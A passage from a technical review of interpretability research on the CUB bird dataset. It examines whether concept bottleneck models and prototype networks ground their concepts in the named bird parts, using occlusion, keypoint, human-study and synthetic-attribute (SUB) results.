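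In one example, a standard CBM gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%, with a heat map centred on the bird's underside. The probability was still 82.7% with the whole head removed from the picture.

Huang and colleagues blame the step in which an ordinary network averages its features over the whole image before predicting any concept. Their model instead learns 2,000 prototypes, which are vectors that it compares with the features at each position, and predicts the concepts from each prototype's best match. Three additional training losses improve localisation. Two keep the network's feature map aligned with the image, and the third pulls together the peaks of concepts that name the same part and pushes apart those that name different parts. On ResNet34, the prototypes alone scored 43.2% and the full model 70.5%. The full model's species accuracy was also higher than the standard CBM's,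 at 81.1% compared with 79.1%.

Their model never trains on keypoints, but it receives information about which concepts share a part. The comparison with older models is also imperfect, because their model's maps come from its prototypes while the older models' maps come from Grad-CAM++. A position in a deep network's feature map can depend on most of the image, so a peak over the wing doesn't prove that the information came from the wing. Their occlusion test gives some evidence that the full model uses the relevant region, since blacking it out reduced that model's concept accuracy much more than that of the version without the additional losses.

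### Hiding the part, and hiding another one

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues masked either the part each concept names or an unrelated part, and measured the average absolute change in the concept's score. In a well-grounded model, the score should change a lot when the named part is masked and only a little when the unrelated part is.

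| Model and images | Named part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, artificial shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| CBM, everyday scenes (COCO) | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CBM, CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM, CUB | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CEM, CUB | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Probabilistic CBM, CUB | 0.008 | 0.007 |

The first row shows that the test can detect when a score depends on the right place. The images in that row contain triangles and squares, and knowing one shape doesn't help predict another. On CUB, all four models respond almost equally to both masks.

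The comparison between the columns is more informative than the size of the CUB numbers. The average includes every concept, and most concepts are absent from any given bird, so their scores have little room to fall. The masks were also fairly mild, since they left out any pixel closer to another part than to the one being masked. But Raman and colleagues removed this restriction in a separate test on tails and enlarged the mask until its radius was 30% of the image width. Even then, most confident predictions about the tail changed little. Filling the masks with average values instead of black gave similar results.

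The probabilistic CBM represents each concept by a distribution of vectors. Raman and colleagues count it and the CEM as possible improvements, partly because the two models' scores change less. Saralajew and colleagues interpret the same numbers as a sign that the models are insensitive to the named part. This second interpretation fits the CUB results better, because a model that ignored the photograph would score zero in both columns.

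Correlations between concepts help to explain how a model can predict a tail it can't see. Suppose it already predicts some other concepts perfectly, and $s$ clues among them, such as "white belly", each occur in at least a share $\beta$ of images. Suppose each clue also predicts the tail's colour with an error of at most $\alpha$ (a different $\alpha$ from the one in PCK). Raman and colleagues prove that some predictor can then name the colour from those concepts alone with

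$$\text{error} \leq \alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

The second term is the chance that none of the clues occurs, if they occur independently. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.3$ and ten clues, the error is at most 7.8%. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a predictor, but class-level labels make one easy to find, because a model that recognises the species can predict every label.

### Models without human concept labels

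Instead of CUB's attribute labels, label-free CBMs use a language model to list the concepts and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to estimate which ones are present. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that CBMs rely on the implicit assumption that their concept representations both detect and locate concepts.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, tested whether concept scores depend on the part they name, using 300 CUB photographs in which they had marked the parts themselves. For each concept present in a photograph, they blacked out the box around the part it names. On average, concept scores retained 87.2% of their value in the original label-free CBM and 90.4% in VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to label its training images.

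Those percentages make the models look slightly less responsive than they are. The scores run from 0 to 1, and a model with no evidence either way would give 0.5, not 0. The reported averages imply that the label-free CBM's score fell from about 0.86 to 0.75, roughly 30% of the way to 0.5, compared with about 22% for VLG-CBM. Both are still weak responses to hiding the whole part, and without control masks, some of the drop may be due to the black box used to cover it.

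Jeon and colleagues' model assigns one prototype to each concept. CLIP guides what the prototype learns by comparing small patches of the image with the concept's name, and an additional loss pushes the concept score to depend on the regions that match the prototype. The model kept 79.3% of its score, or about half of the score's distance from 0.5. Its species accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 73.2% for the label-free CBM.

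Its heat maps contained the right keypoint for 72.4% of concepts, up from 65.3%. However, this measure favours large maps, since a map that covers the whole bird contains every keypoint. The maps also covered more of the part's box, 51.2% compared with 37.6% before. The overlap between map and box, which also penalises heat outside the box, rose only from 28.3% to 29.7%. The maps probably grew as well as moving closer to the right part, so the occlusion result is better evidence of improvement.

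### Local scores that peak on the head

Saralajew and colleagues used the 33-pixel-patch model from their accuracy experiments, which let them trace every concept score back to one patch without heat maps. They trained the model once with class-level labels and once with the crowd workers' instance-level labels. They tested a concept only if it was present, the model had predicted it correctly, the worker had rated it at least "probably", and its keypoint was visible. This left about 68,000 and 77,000 image–concept pairs.

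| Named part | PCK at 0.15, class-level labels | PCK at 0.15, instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All parts | 0.42 | 0.48 |

With class-level labels, body, wing and tail concepts mostly peak on the head. The score of 0.80 for head concepts is therefore weak evidence of grounding, because a model that always peaked on the head would also score well on them.

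This is probably because the model learns to use whichever patch best predicts the label. With class-level labels, a photograph may be labeled "white tail" even when the tail is out of the frame, and a head that identifies the species can predict that label more reliably than the tail can.

Instance-level labels weaken this shortcut. Head concepts were 4.4 times as likely as body concepts to peak in the right place with class-level labels, but only 1.3 times as likely with instance-level labels. The overall gain is modest because the results for head concepts got worse. Saralajew and colleagues also compared concepts that share a description but name different parts, such as a white belly and a white throat, and checked whether each concept's score peaked closer to its own part than to the other. It did so 51.9% of the time with class-level labels and 56.9% with instance-level labels, where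 chance is 50%. Small patches limit how much of the bird can affect a score, but they don't ensure that the model uses the right patch.

### Blurring parts in two models

Saralajew and colleagues then blurred the named parts for this patch-based model and for a CEM, both trained with class-level labels.

| | Patch-based model | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Range of concept scores | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Drop when the named part is blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
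| Drop beyond that of a random mask | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| Drop beyond that of an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Predicted species changes | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The ratio of 0.437 to 0.034 doesn't show that the patch-based model is 13 times as sensitive, because the two scores have different scales and the models also differ in their networks, their image cropping and the image–concept pairs tested. Halving 0.437 wouldn't make the scores comparable, because the patch-based scores measure similarity, while the CEM's are probabilities, which change little near 0 or 1 even when the model's internal value changes substantially. For example, if that value fell from 6 to 4, the probability would fall only from 0.998 to 0.982.

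Comparisons within each column are safer. For the CEM, blurring an unrelated part lowered the score by about 0.031, nearly as much as blurring the named part. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in almost a fifth of cases, and a person looking at the scores would have little idea why. This fits the earlier finding that the CEM's vectors carry species information that its scores don't show.

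The patch-based model responds more to the named part than to the controls, but much of that response comes from the head. Blurring the head lowered scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring the parts named by other concepts lowered their scores by only 0.135.

### What the part tests can't check

Keypoint tests only work for concepts that belong to a part of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues excluded size, overall shape and primary colour because these have no single location. A model could predict a bird's size from the species, the background or the bird itself, and a keypoint test can't show which it used.

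It is hard to place a peak on a small part, which may explain some of the low results for tails and legs. The patch-based model can place a peak only at steps of eight pixels, and these parts are often near the edge of the image. A large part such as a wing has one keypoint, so a peak on the wingtip can be more than 34 pixels from it and count as a miss. Scoring peaks against outlines of the parts would be fairer than scoring them against keypoints.

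Some concepts also allow several locations. Saralajew and colleagues accept either the back or the crown for the colour of the upperparts, so a peak on the head can count as correct. They test only correct predictions, so their results don't show where the evidence comes from when a model wrongly reports a white belly.

### Why a correction can mislead the model

A person who corrects a concept score usually assumes that the score describes the part she is looking at. Suppose a species typically has a white tail, but one photograph shows a young bird with a brown tail. The model gives "white tail" a high score because it recognises the species' head. The person sees the brown tail and sets the score to 0. Her correction is accurate, but it also removes the evidence from the head, so the model may switch from the right species to a wrong one.

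This can happen in a sequential or joint CBM. If the "white tail" score tracked the head throughout training, the class predictor learned to use it as evidence about the head. A class predictor trained on scores that tracked the tail could have learned that young birds of this species have brown tails, so the correction would change its prediction less. An independent CBM avoids that problem, but if it was trained on class-level labels, every bird of the species was labeled as having a white tail, so the same correction could still lead to a wrong prediction.

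Saralajew and colleagues make the general argument and show that concept scores often don't depend on the parts they name, as reliable corrections require. They didn't test interventions, so their results don't show how often real corrections go wrong. To measure that, researchers would need to have people correct only what they can see, both in models whose scores depend on the named parts and in models whose scores don't.

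## Do prototypes learned on CUB match bird parts, and do people agree?

Most prototypes in the best-known prototype network don't stay on one bird part. Only 15% to 32% of them pass the usual test on CUB, depending on the version, compared with about 70% in the best later networks. In the largest human study, people who saw such prototypes accepted more than half of the network's wrong answers.

A prototype network explains its answers with examples instead of named attributes. A CBM might output "black wing: 0.96", whereas a prototype network shows a patch of the new photograph beside a similar patch from a training photograph. Training it doesn't require attribute labels, but viewers have to work out for themselves what the two patches have in common.

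### How ProtoPNet names a bird

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. It starts with an ordinary image network pretrained on ImageNet, which turns a photograph cropped to the bird into a feature map, a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. ProtoPNet also learns ten prototypes for each of the 200 species, 2,000 in all. Each prototype is a vector of the same length as those in the grid.

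For prototype $p_j$, the network computes the squared distance to the vector $z$ at each of the 49 positions, converts the distances into similarities, and keeps the highest:

$$s_j = \max_{z}\,\log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31 under the formula.

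For each species, the network then multiplies the 2,000 similarities by learned weights and adds up the results. The weights start at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others, and the last stage of training pushes the negative ones towards 0. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarity was 6.499 for a head prototype and 4.392 for a wing prototype, so with weights of 1 they would add 10.9 to that species' total.

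During the main stage of training, two extra terms in the loss shape the prototypes. One pulls at least one position in each photograph towards a prototype of its own species, and the other pushes the photograph's positions away from the prototypes of other species. The training procedure then replaces every prototype with the nearest vector from a training photograph of its species, which is why a prototype can be shown as a picture. To draw it, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and cut out the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of pixels. As with the concept scores in the previous section, the similarity score may depend on pixels outside that rectangle.

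*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype-based models, gives three reasons researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but whether the prototypes are meaningful has to be tested. Chen and colleagues supported this third claim with examples, such as a prototype whose nearest patches were all heads of black-footed albatrosses. They chose not to measure how meaningful the prototypes were, partly because the labelled concepts then available didn't suit fine-grained classes.

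CUB suited prototype networks for the same reasons it suited CBMs. ProtoPNet needed only species labels and bounding boxes, and it classified cropped photographs with 76.1–80.2% accuracy, at most 3.5 points below the same network without prototypes. CUB also includes part positions that ProtoPNet never uses in training, so researchers can check the prototypes against them. Later prototype networks mostly used CUB too, which made their results easy to compare.

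### Consistency and stability

*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) defines two scores based on CUB's part positions. For prototype $j$ and test photograph $x$, the method places a 72 × 72 pixel box around the prototype's peak and records which of CUB's 15 part keypoints fall inside it as a list $o^j(x)$ of ones and zeros, one entry per part.

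The consistency score asks whether the same part keeps turning up. Let $I_j$ be the test photographs of the prototype's own species, and average the lists over them:

$$a^j=\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x\in I_j}o^j(x),\qquad S_{\text{con}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_i a^j_i\ge 0.8\right]$$

A prototype is consistent if some part lies in its box in at least 80% of the photographs, and $S_{\text{con}}$ is the share of the $M$ prototypes that are consistent. The stability score adds random noise $\xi$ to each photograph and counts how often the list stays exactly the same:

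$$S_{\text{sta}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x\in I_j}\mathbf{1}\left[o^j(x)=o^j(x+\xi)\right]$$

Take one invented prototype and ten test photographs of its species.

| Photographs | Parts in the box | Parts in the box after noise | Same list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | beak, crown | beak, crown | yes |
| 6 | beak, crown | beak | no |
| 7 | beak, throat | beak, throat | yes |
| 8 | beak | wing | no |
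| 9 | crown | crown | yes |
| 10 | wing | wing | yes |

The beak is in the box in eight photographs, the crown in seven, and the throat and wing in one each. The beak has the highest share, 0.8, which is just enough for the prototype to count as consistent. The lists match in eight photographs, so its stability is also 0.8. Photograph 6 counts as unstable, although the peak may have moved by only a pixel or two. In photograph 10 the prototype fired on the wing both times, and this still counts as stable.

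If the peak in photograph 8 had been on the wing from the start, the beak's share would have been 0.7 and the prototype would have counted as inconsistent, just like one with peaks scattered over the whole bird. The test is also easier for some parts than others. Several keypoints lie close together on the head, so a peak can move around there and its box can still contain the beak. A leg prototype will usually fail if the legs are hidden in more than a fifth of the photographs, since those photographs stay in the average. A prototype that always peaks on a wing could still fail, because CUB marks the left and right wings separately. If the score keeps them separate and half the birds face each way, neither wing reaches 80%.

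### What the scores show

ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1% to 31.6% across five pretrained networks, and its stability from 53.8% to 60.4%. Huang and colleagues concluded that most of its prototypes can't be interpreted as object parts, and that selected pictures had given too favourable an impression. The score's quirks probably make ProtoPNet look somewhat worse than it is, but they also apply to later methods, some of which score far better.

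One of these is their own model, which adds a loss that keeps the deep feature map aligned with the image and lets prototypes count only towards their own species' score. The second change addresses a conflict in ProtoPNet's training, which penalises a chipping sparrow wing prototype for also matching a field sparrow's wing, even though the two look almost the same. This penalty discourages prototypes from representing features that species share, and most of CUB's attributes are shared.

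*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for more recent methods. OPAL gives each species five fixed directions in the output space instead of learning prototype vectors. All 1,000 directions compete at each position in the image, and the network keeps each direction's highest value.

| Method | Consistency | Stability | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 16.4% | 23.2% | 71.2% |
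| ProtoPNet | 28.3% | 56.7% | 78.0% |
| ProtoPool | 35.7% | 58.4% | 81.5% |
| TesNet | 48.6% | 60.0% | 82.7% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 62.1% | 70.8% | 85.1% |
| PIP-Net | 49.8% | 89.7% | 84.3% |
| OPAL | 50.5% | 75.9% | 85.6% |
| LucidPPN | 71.2% | 66.3% | 81.5% |

The first five rows use the same pretrained network, ResNet152, and the last three use a newer one, so small differences between the two groups mean little. Carretero and colleagues rank OPAL second on both scores, but their comparison leaves out Huang and colleagues' model, and including it would put OPAL third for consistency. They also suggest that LucidPPN leads partly because it is trained with part outlines from another model.

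Of the five fine-grained datasets in the *OPAL* paper, only CUB has the part labels that these scores need. For cars, pets, dogs and flowers, the evidence that a prototype keeps to one part is example pictures, which had made ProtoPNet look better than it was. Huang and colleagues also tested their model on PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet pictures with labelled parts, but CUB remains the main benchmark.

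Huang and colleagues found that more accurate prototype networks generally had higher consistency and stability, and they hoped this would reconcile accuracy with interpretability. Within ProtoPNet, species with more consistent prototypes were also easier to classify, and consistency rose during training. But accuracy and consistency can both improve with training without either causing the other, and a species that is easy to see may do well on both measures. The trend also has exceptions in their own table, where the two least accurate versions of ProtoPNet, both at 78.0% accuracy, are the two most consistent.

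Later results further weaken the link between accuracy and consistency, so high accuracy is poor evidence that the prototypes are good. LucidPPN has the highest consistency in the table but lower accuracy than PIP-Net and OPAL. When Carretero and colleagues removed OPAL's competition between directions and its use of the highest value, accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, but consistency fell from 50.5% to 40.3%. In *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024) take a trained classifier and split each class's weight vector into a sum of prototypes. The classifier's predictions stay the same, and they report better consistency and stability on CUB than earlier prototype networks.

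Neither score penalises repetition. If all ten prototypes of a species fired on the beak, all ten could count as consistent, even though the explanation would repeat one piece of evidence ten times. Carretero and colleagues measured repetition separately, by counting the different positions at which the five prototypes of a species peaked in each CUB photograph. The average was about 4.9 for the full model and about 1.9 with only the competition removed. Several of the full model's positions could still be neighbours on the head.

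### Similar to the network, different to the eye

ProtoPNet's explanations rely on the assumption that patches have similar vectors if and only if people see them as similar. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) tested both directions on CUB with three versions of ProtoPNet.

They first chose a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as the bird's head, and searched for a small change to the photograph that would move the match elsewhere. They limited the change to 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, too little for a person to notice. In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it originally had for the head. The network still named the right species. These were deliberate attacks, which can fool most neural networks, so they show that a prototype's match can differ from what a person sees, but not that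 it often does.

The other experiment is closer to what could happen by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 species at random, heavily compressed their training photographs as JPEG files, and trained ProtoPNet on the mix of compressed and uncompressed photographs. They then replaced compressed test photographs that the network had classified correctly with the uncompressed originals. The two versions look nearly identical, but in the examples they show, the similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply. The network had learned to use traces of compression as evidence for those species, and users could not see this from its explanations.

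A real dataset could contain a similar cue if, say, many photographs of one species came from the same camera. Hoffmann and colleagues mostly present examples rather than rates, and they don't dispute that prototypes are often useful. They report that training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate.

### What people made of the explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of explanation on people. GradCAM, which works on an ordinary trained network, and BagNet, the small-patch network described earlier, produce heat maps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree use prototypes, which ProtoTree arranges in a decision tree. There were 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each, 950 people in all. All four methods were tested on photographs from CUB's test set, and the heat maps were also tested on ImageNet's validation set.

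In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the one they thought was right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues hid the class names in both tasks because otherwise people could have recognised an ImageNet object and ignored the explanation.

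| Images and explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right class picked, model correct | Right class picked, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| CUB, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| CUB, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| CUB, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |
| ImageNet, GradCAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
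| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

Participants tended to believe a prediction when they were shown an explanation for it. On CUB, ProtoPNet's explanations best helped them tell right predictions from wrong ones, with a gap of 19.6 percentage points between the acceptance rates, but they still accepted 53.6% of the wrong predictions.

People did better on the distinction task, at least when the model was correct. With GradCAM on CUB, they picked the right class 71.2% of the time when the model was correct and 26.4% when it was wrong, which is close to chance. In those wrong cases, they identified the class the model had predicted 53.6% of the time. They may have been choosing the most convincing heat map, which works only when the model is right. Kim and colleagues tested prototype networks on this task using only correct predictions, so it is still unknown whether prototypes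 help people find the right class when the model is wrong.

Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matched patch. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, where a negative rank correlation would indicate agreement, Kim and colleagues found −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, neither statistically significant. They interpreted this as a gap between people and the model. But the reported p-values fit a calculation on only ten points, presumably one for each prototype rank, and with ten points even −0.6 would not be significant. The ProtoPNet result is therefore compatible with moderate agreement, and the evidence for a gap is much stronger for ProtoTree.

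Participants saw simplified explanations because the full versions had overwhelmed people in pilot studies. They saw ProtoPNet's matched patches without most of the scores and weights, and made only the last two decisions in a ProtoTree. The section on changing the labelled images discusses the same limit on how much explanation people can use, but for named concepts. None of the studies recruited bird experts, who might notice when a matched patch shows the wrong kind of wing bar.

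Kim and colleagues also checked whether GradCAM heat maps that fitted the object's location better were more convincing, and found almost no correlation between location fit and participants' confidence. A good score against location labels therefore can't replace a study with people.

### The right place, but which property?

*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype that shows the head of a white pelican. The prototype could respond to the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape, and a viewer can't tell which from the picture.

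Nauta and colleagues alter a photograph's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture, one at a time, and measure how far the prototype's similarity score falls at the same position. If a score of 5.0 falls to 4.8 when the hue changes and to 2.0 when a filter blurs the texture, texture matters far more than hue to this match. To describe a prototype in general, they average these drops over the training photographs, giving more weight to photographs that match the prototype well.

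One ProtoPNet prototype, taken from a spotted catbird, a green bird with a dotted pattern, also matched a patch of another species with quite different colours. Measurements using altered photographs showed that texture, contrast and shape produced the match and that hue was unimportant, although a person would probably have taken the prototype to mean "green". These alterations aren't perfectly selective, since smoothing away fine texture may also weaken edges, and an altered photograph may look unlike anything in the training data. They still test directly which visual properties matter to a match, which CUB's part positions cannot do.

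If the catbird prototype always fired on the breast, it would count as perfectly consistent whether it responded to green feathers, dots or compression artifacts. Testing it on more photographs of the same kind wouldn't help, because the consistency score uses only the prototype's own species, whose breasts are nearly all both green and dotted. Part labels can show where a prototype fires and whether it stays there when noise is added, but not which property of that place it responds to, so a user who sees a patch of breast can only guess that the property is "green".

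## Do concept predictions follow when one attribute of a bird is changed?

Concept predictions usually don't follow when one attribute of a bird is changed. When researchers generated pictures of familiar species with one unfamiliar attribute, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown, the best concept model trained on CUB predicted the new attribute 46% of the time, while people recognised it 94% of the time. Some models predicted the old attribute more often than the new one. Experiments on computer-drawn birds suggest that these errors occur mainly because the models have access to the rest of the bird when predicting the attributes of each part.

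### Why photographs of real birds can't settle the question

For a typical photograph of a blue jay, a model that outputs the species' attribute list gives the same answer as one that uses the visible crown, so testing on more such photographs cannot distinguish them. The voted labels contain only 200 of the $2^{112}$ possible combinations of 112 yes-or-no attributes, one per species, and the test photographs repeat the combinations used in training.

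Atypical birds, such as females and young birds, don't help much because they tend to differ from the typical bird in several attributes at once. A species that the model has never seen also differs from the familiar ones in many ways, so a wrong answer about its crown could have many causes.

Changing the color of a bird's crown is a more decisive test than hiding the crown, as the occlusion tests do. "Blue" is still a reasonable prediction for a blue jay whose crown is hidden, but if the crown is visibly yellow, predicting "blue" shows that the model isn't using the crown's color. The cleanest test therefore changes one attribute and leaves the rest of the bird unchanged.

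### How SUB was made

For *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) made 38,400 synthetic pictures of this kind. To choose the species, they had an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, draw 20 pictures of each CUB species, and kept the 33 species for which a classifier trained on CUB named all 20 correctly. To choose the attributes, they asked InternVL-2.5-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures, multiple-choice questions about the CUB photographs. They kept the 45 attributes that it identified with at least 90% accuracy.

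FLUX has much the same weakness as the models under test. Given a prompt for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it tends to generate an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues solved this by generating two linked pictures. FLUX starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. Both pictures start from the same noise, but one prompt describes a blue jay with a yellow crown and the other describes a bird of any species with a yellow crown, which is easier for FLUX to generate.

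At each step, FLUX predicts the noise to remove from each picture, $\epsilon^{(1)}$ and $\epsilon^{(2)}$. For each element $i$, the method compares the two predictions and averages them where they are close:

$$\mu_i=\begin{cases}\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\epsilon^{(1)}_i+\epsilon^{(2)}_i\right) & \text{if } |\epsilon^{(1)}_i-\epsilon^{(2)}_i| \text{ is in the smallest share } \eta \text{ of differences}\\[4pt] \epsilon^{(1)}_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

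The share $\eta$ starts at 1, so the two pictures are identical while their rough layout forms. It then falls to 0, which lets one picture become a blue jay while keeping the yellow crown. The method discards the other picture, which is only a guide. Some changes need a particular species as the guide, such as a song sparrow for a striped breast or a hummingbird for a needle-shaped bill.

The 33 species and 45 attributes make 1,485 pairs, and Bader and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each pair. They then used InternVL to check whether each picture showed the intended attribute. For each pair, they kept the 50 pictures that passed with the highest InternVL confidence. They dropped pairs with fewer than 50 passing pictures, which left 831 pairs.

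Finally, four volunteers checked 40 pictures per attribute. Bader and colleagues dropped attributes that the volunteers clearly saw in fewer than 90% of the pictures. They also dropped pairs if the attribute was often wrong, if other things had changed too much, or if the species already had the attribute. The final set has 768 pairs with 50 pictures each.

This filtering explains why descriptions of SUB give different numbers of concepts. The preprint's abstract gives 45, the number of candidates, while the conference version's abstract gives 32, the number left after filtering. Of these 32 attributes, 27 are colours, four are patterns and one is a bill shape, so SUB mostly tests colour. Only 17 of the 32 are among the 112 concepts that CBMs usually learn, and the CBM results below cover only those 17.

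For these 17 attributes, the volunteers judged 98.9% of SUB's labels correct. In CUB, when the voted label for one of these attributes is "present", the worker who labelled the photograph agreed only 57.5% of the time. The comparison favours SUB somewhat, because its volunteers knew which attribute to look for, while CUB's workers had to choose from a list. When volunteers labelled SUB pictures from a list, they chose the intended attribute 94.0% of the time.

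### How concept bottleneck models scored

Bader and colleagues report how often each model detects the new attribute and how often it correctly predicts that the old one is absent. These rates are easier to interpret when compared with what some simple strategies would score.

| Strategy | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the old attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the named part | 100% | 0% |
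| Recognise the species and recite its list | 0% | 100% |
| Always answer "absent" | 0% | 0% |
| Answer "present" at random a fifth of the time | 20% | 20% |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 50% |

The difference between the columns is 100 points for a model that reads the part, −100 for one that recites, and zero for any kind of guessing. The next table gives the actual results in the same form. "Confidence" means the training labels also reflected how certain the workers were.

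| Model | Training labels | Reports new | Still reports old | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | voted | 40.8% | 48.4% | −7.6 |
| Joint CBM | voted | 34.3% | 46.0% | −11.7 |
| Independent CBM | voted, confidence | 12.9% | 6.0% | +6.9 |
| Joint CBM | voted, confidence | 5.8% | 6.0% | −0.2 |
| Independent CBM | workers' | 32.8% | 26.4% | +6.4 |
| Joint CBM | workers' | 27.1% | 32.9% | −5.8 |
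| Independent CBM | workers', confidence | 11.2% | 8.4% | +2.8 |
| Joint CBM | workers', confidence | 6.1% | 7.6% | −1.5 |
| One network per concept | voted | 0.4% | 0.0% | +0.4 |
| CEM | voted | 45.7% | 12.8% | +32.9 |
| People | none | 94.0% | 3.2% | +90.8 |

Bader and colleagues emphasise that every model detects the new attribute less often than a coin flip would. That comparison is too harsh, because most training labels are "absent", and a model that guessed "present" as often as it appears in those labels would report the new attribute only about 20% of the time. Comparing how often the models report the new and old attributes gives better evidence, and the results are still poor. The two CBMs trained on plain voted labels match about 96% of those labels on real CUB photographs, but on SUB they report the old attribute more often than the new one.

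The network-per-concept model seems to have learned very little in this experiment, so its result is probably not evidence for or against memorised species. It matches 79.4% of the labels on CUB, about what always answering "absent" would achieve, and its SUB scores follow the same pattern.

With each kind of label, the joint CBM does worse than the independent one by 4 to 12 points, as one would expect if species labels make concept scores depend less on the bird parts they describe. Training on the workers' labels also helps when the labels ignore confidence, probably because a model that predicts the species' attribute list then matches fewer of them. The results have no error bars, and the figures for old attributes cover only pictures of species whose voted list includes another attribute of the same kind, so small differences may not mean much.

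The CEM's better result on SUB is surprising because hiding the named part barely changed CEM scores in the occlusion tests. This CEM matches 81.3% of the CUB labels, compared with 94.9% for the one Saralajew and colleagues trained on voted labels. Its SUB result could therefore come from a difference in training rather than from how CEMs represent concepts.

### How vision-language models scored

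CLIP and similar models learn from huge collections of pictures with text, which might include more combinations of attributes than CUB does. Bader and colleagues tested six of these models by having each match a picture to one option from a group, such as all the crown colours, or to "none". The models chose the new attribute 39–47% of the time, compared with 9.3% by chance. They chose the old one 18–27% of the time, two to three times as often as chance. The group behind SUB calls this a form of hallucination on its website (EML Munich, 2025).

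These models at least rank the new attribute above the old one. Their scores can't be compared directly with those of the CBMs, which make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each attribute. It is also unclear how much of their difficulty comes from unfamiliar combinations. On ordinary CUB photographs they match about 78% of the voted labels for SUB's attributes, compared with 73.3% by chance, so they may recognize these attributes poorly in any combination. But the voted labels are a poor test of this, because the CUB workers' own answers match only 69.3% by the same measure.

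### Three explanations for the failures

Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from the species instead of from the part itself. They show a CBM that gives a blue jay with a yellow crown exactly the attribute list of an ordinary blue jay. But one example doesn't show how often this happens, and the standard CBMs predict the new attribute in more than a third of the pictures, which would be impossible if they always output the original species' list. They may sometimes output the list of another species that has the new attribute. A researcher could test this by comparing each set of predictions with all 200 species lists, as Saralajew and colleagues did for real photographs. If predictions for SUB pictures are as close to some species' list as predictions for real photographs are, the models are probably outputting species lists.

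The pictures might also look strange to a model trained on photographs. The obvious control is to generate unaltered blue jays with the same method and check whether the model still predicts a blue crown. If it fails on those too, the new attribute isn't the problem. SUB doesn't include such before-and-after pairs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) introduced two datasets of them, synCUB and synCOCO, but for a different purpose. A classifier trained on CUB correctly classified all the generated test images of the 33 chosen species, which is some indirect evidence that the synthetic style isn't a serious obstacle. But those images came from ordinary prompts, and Bader and colleagues chose the species because the classifier had succeeded on them.

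A third possibility, which they raise themselves, is that the training data contain too few combinations for a model to learn that crown colour can vary independently. More data may not solve this. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) points out that even LAION-400M, with about 400 million pictures and their text, has few or no examples of many plausible combinations, such as "melted apple". A good control would be to train models on different numbers of combinations while keeping the number of pictures and the set of attributes fixed. CUB can't be used for this because its birds come in only 200 combinations.

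### What the confidence filter changes

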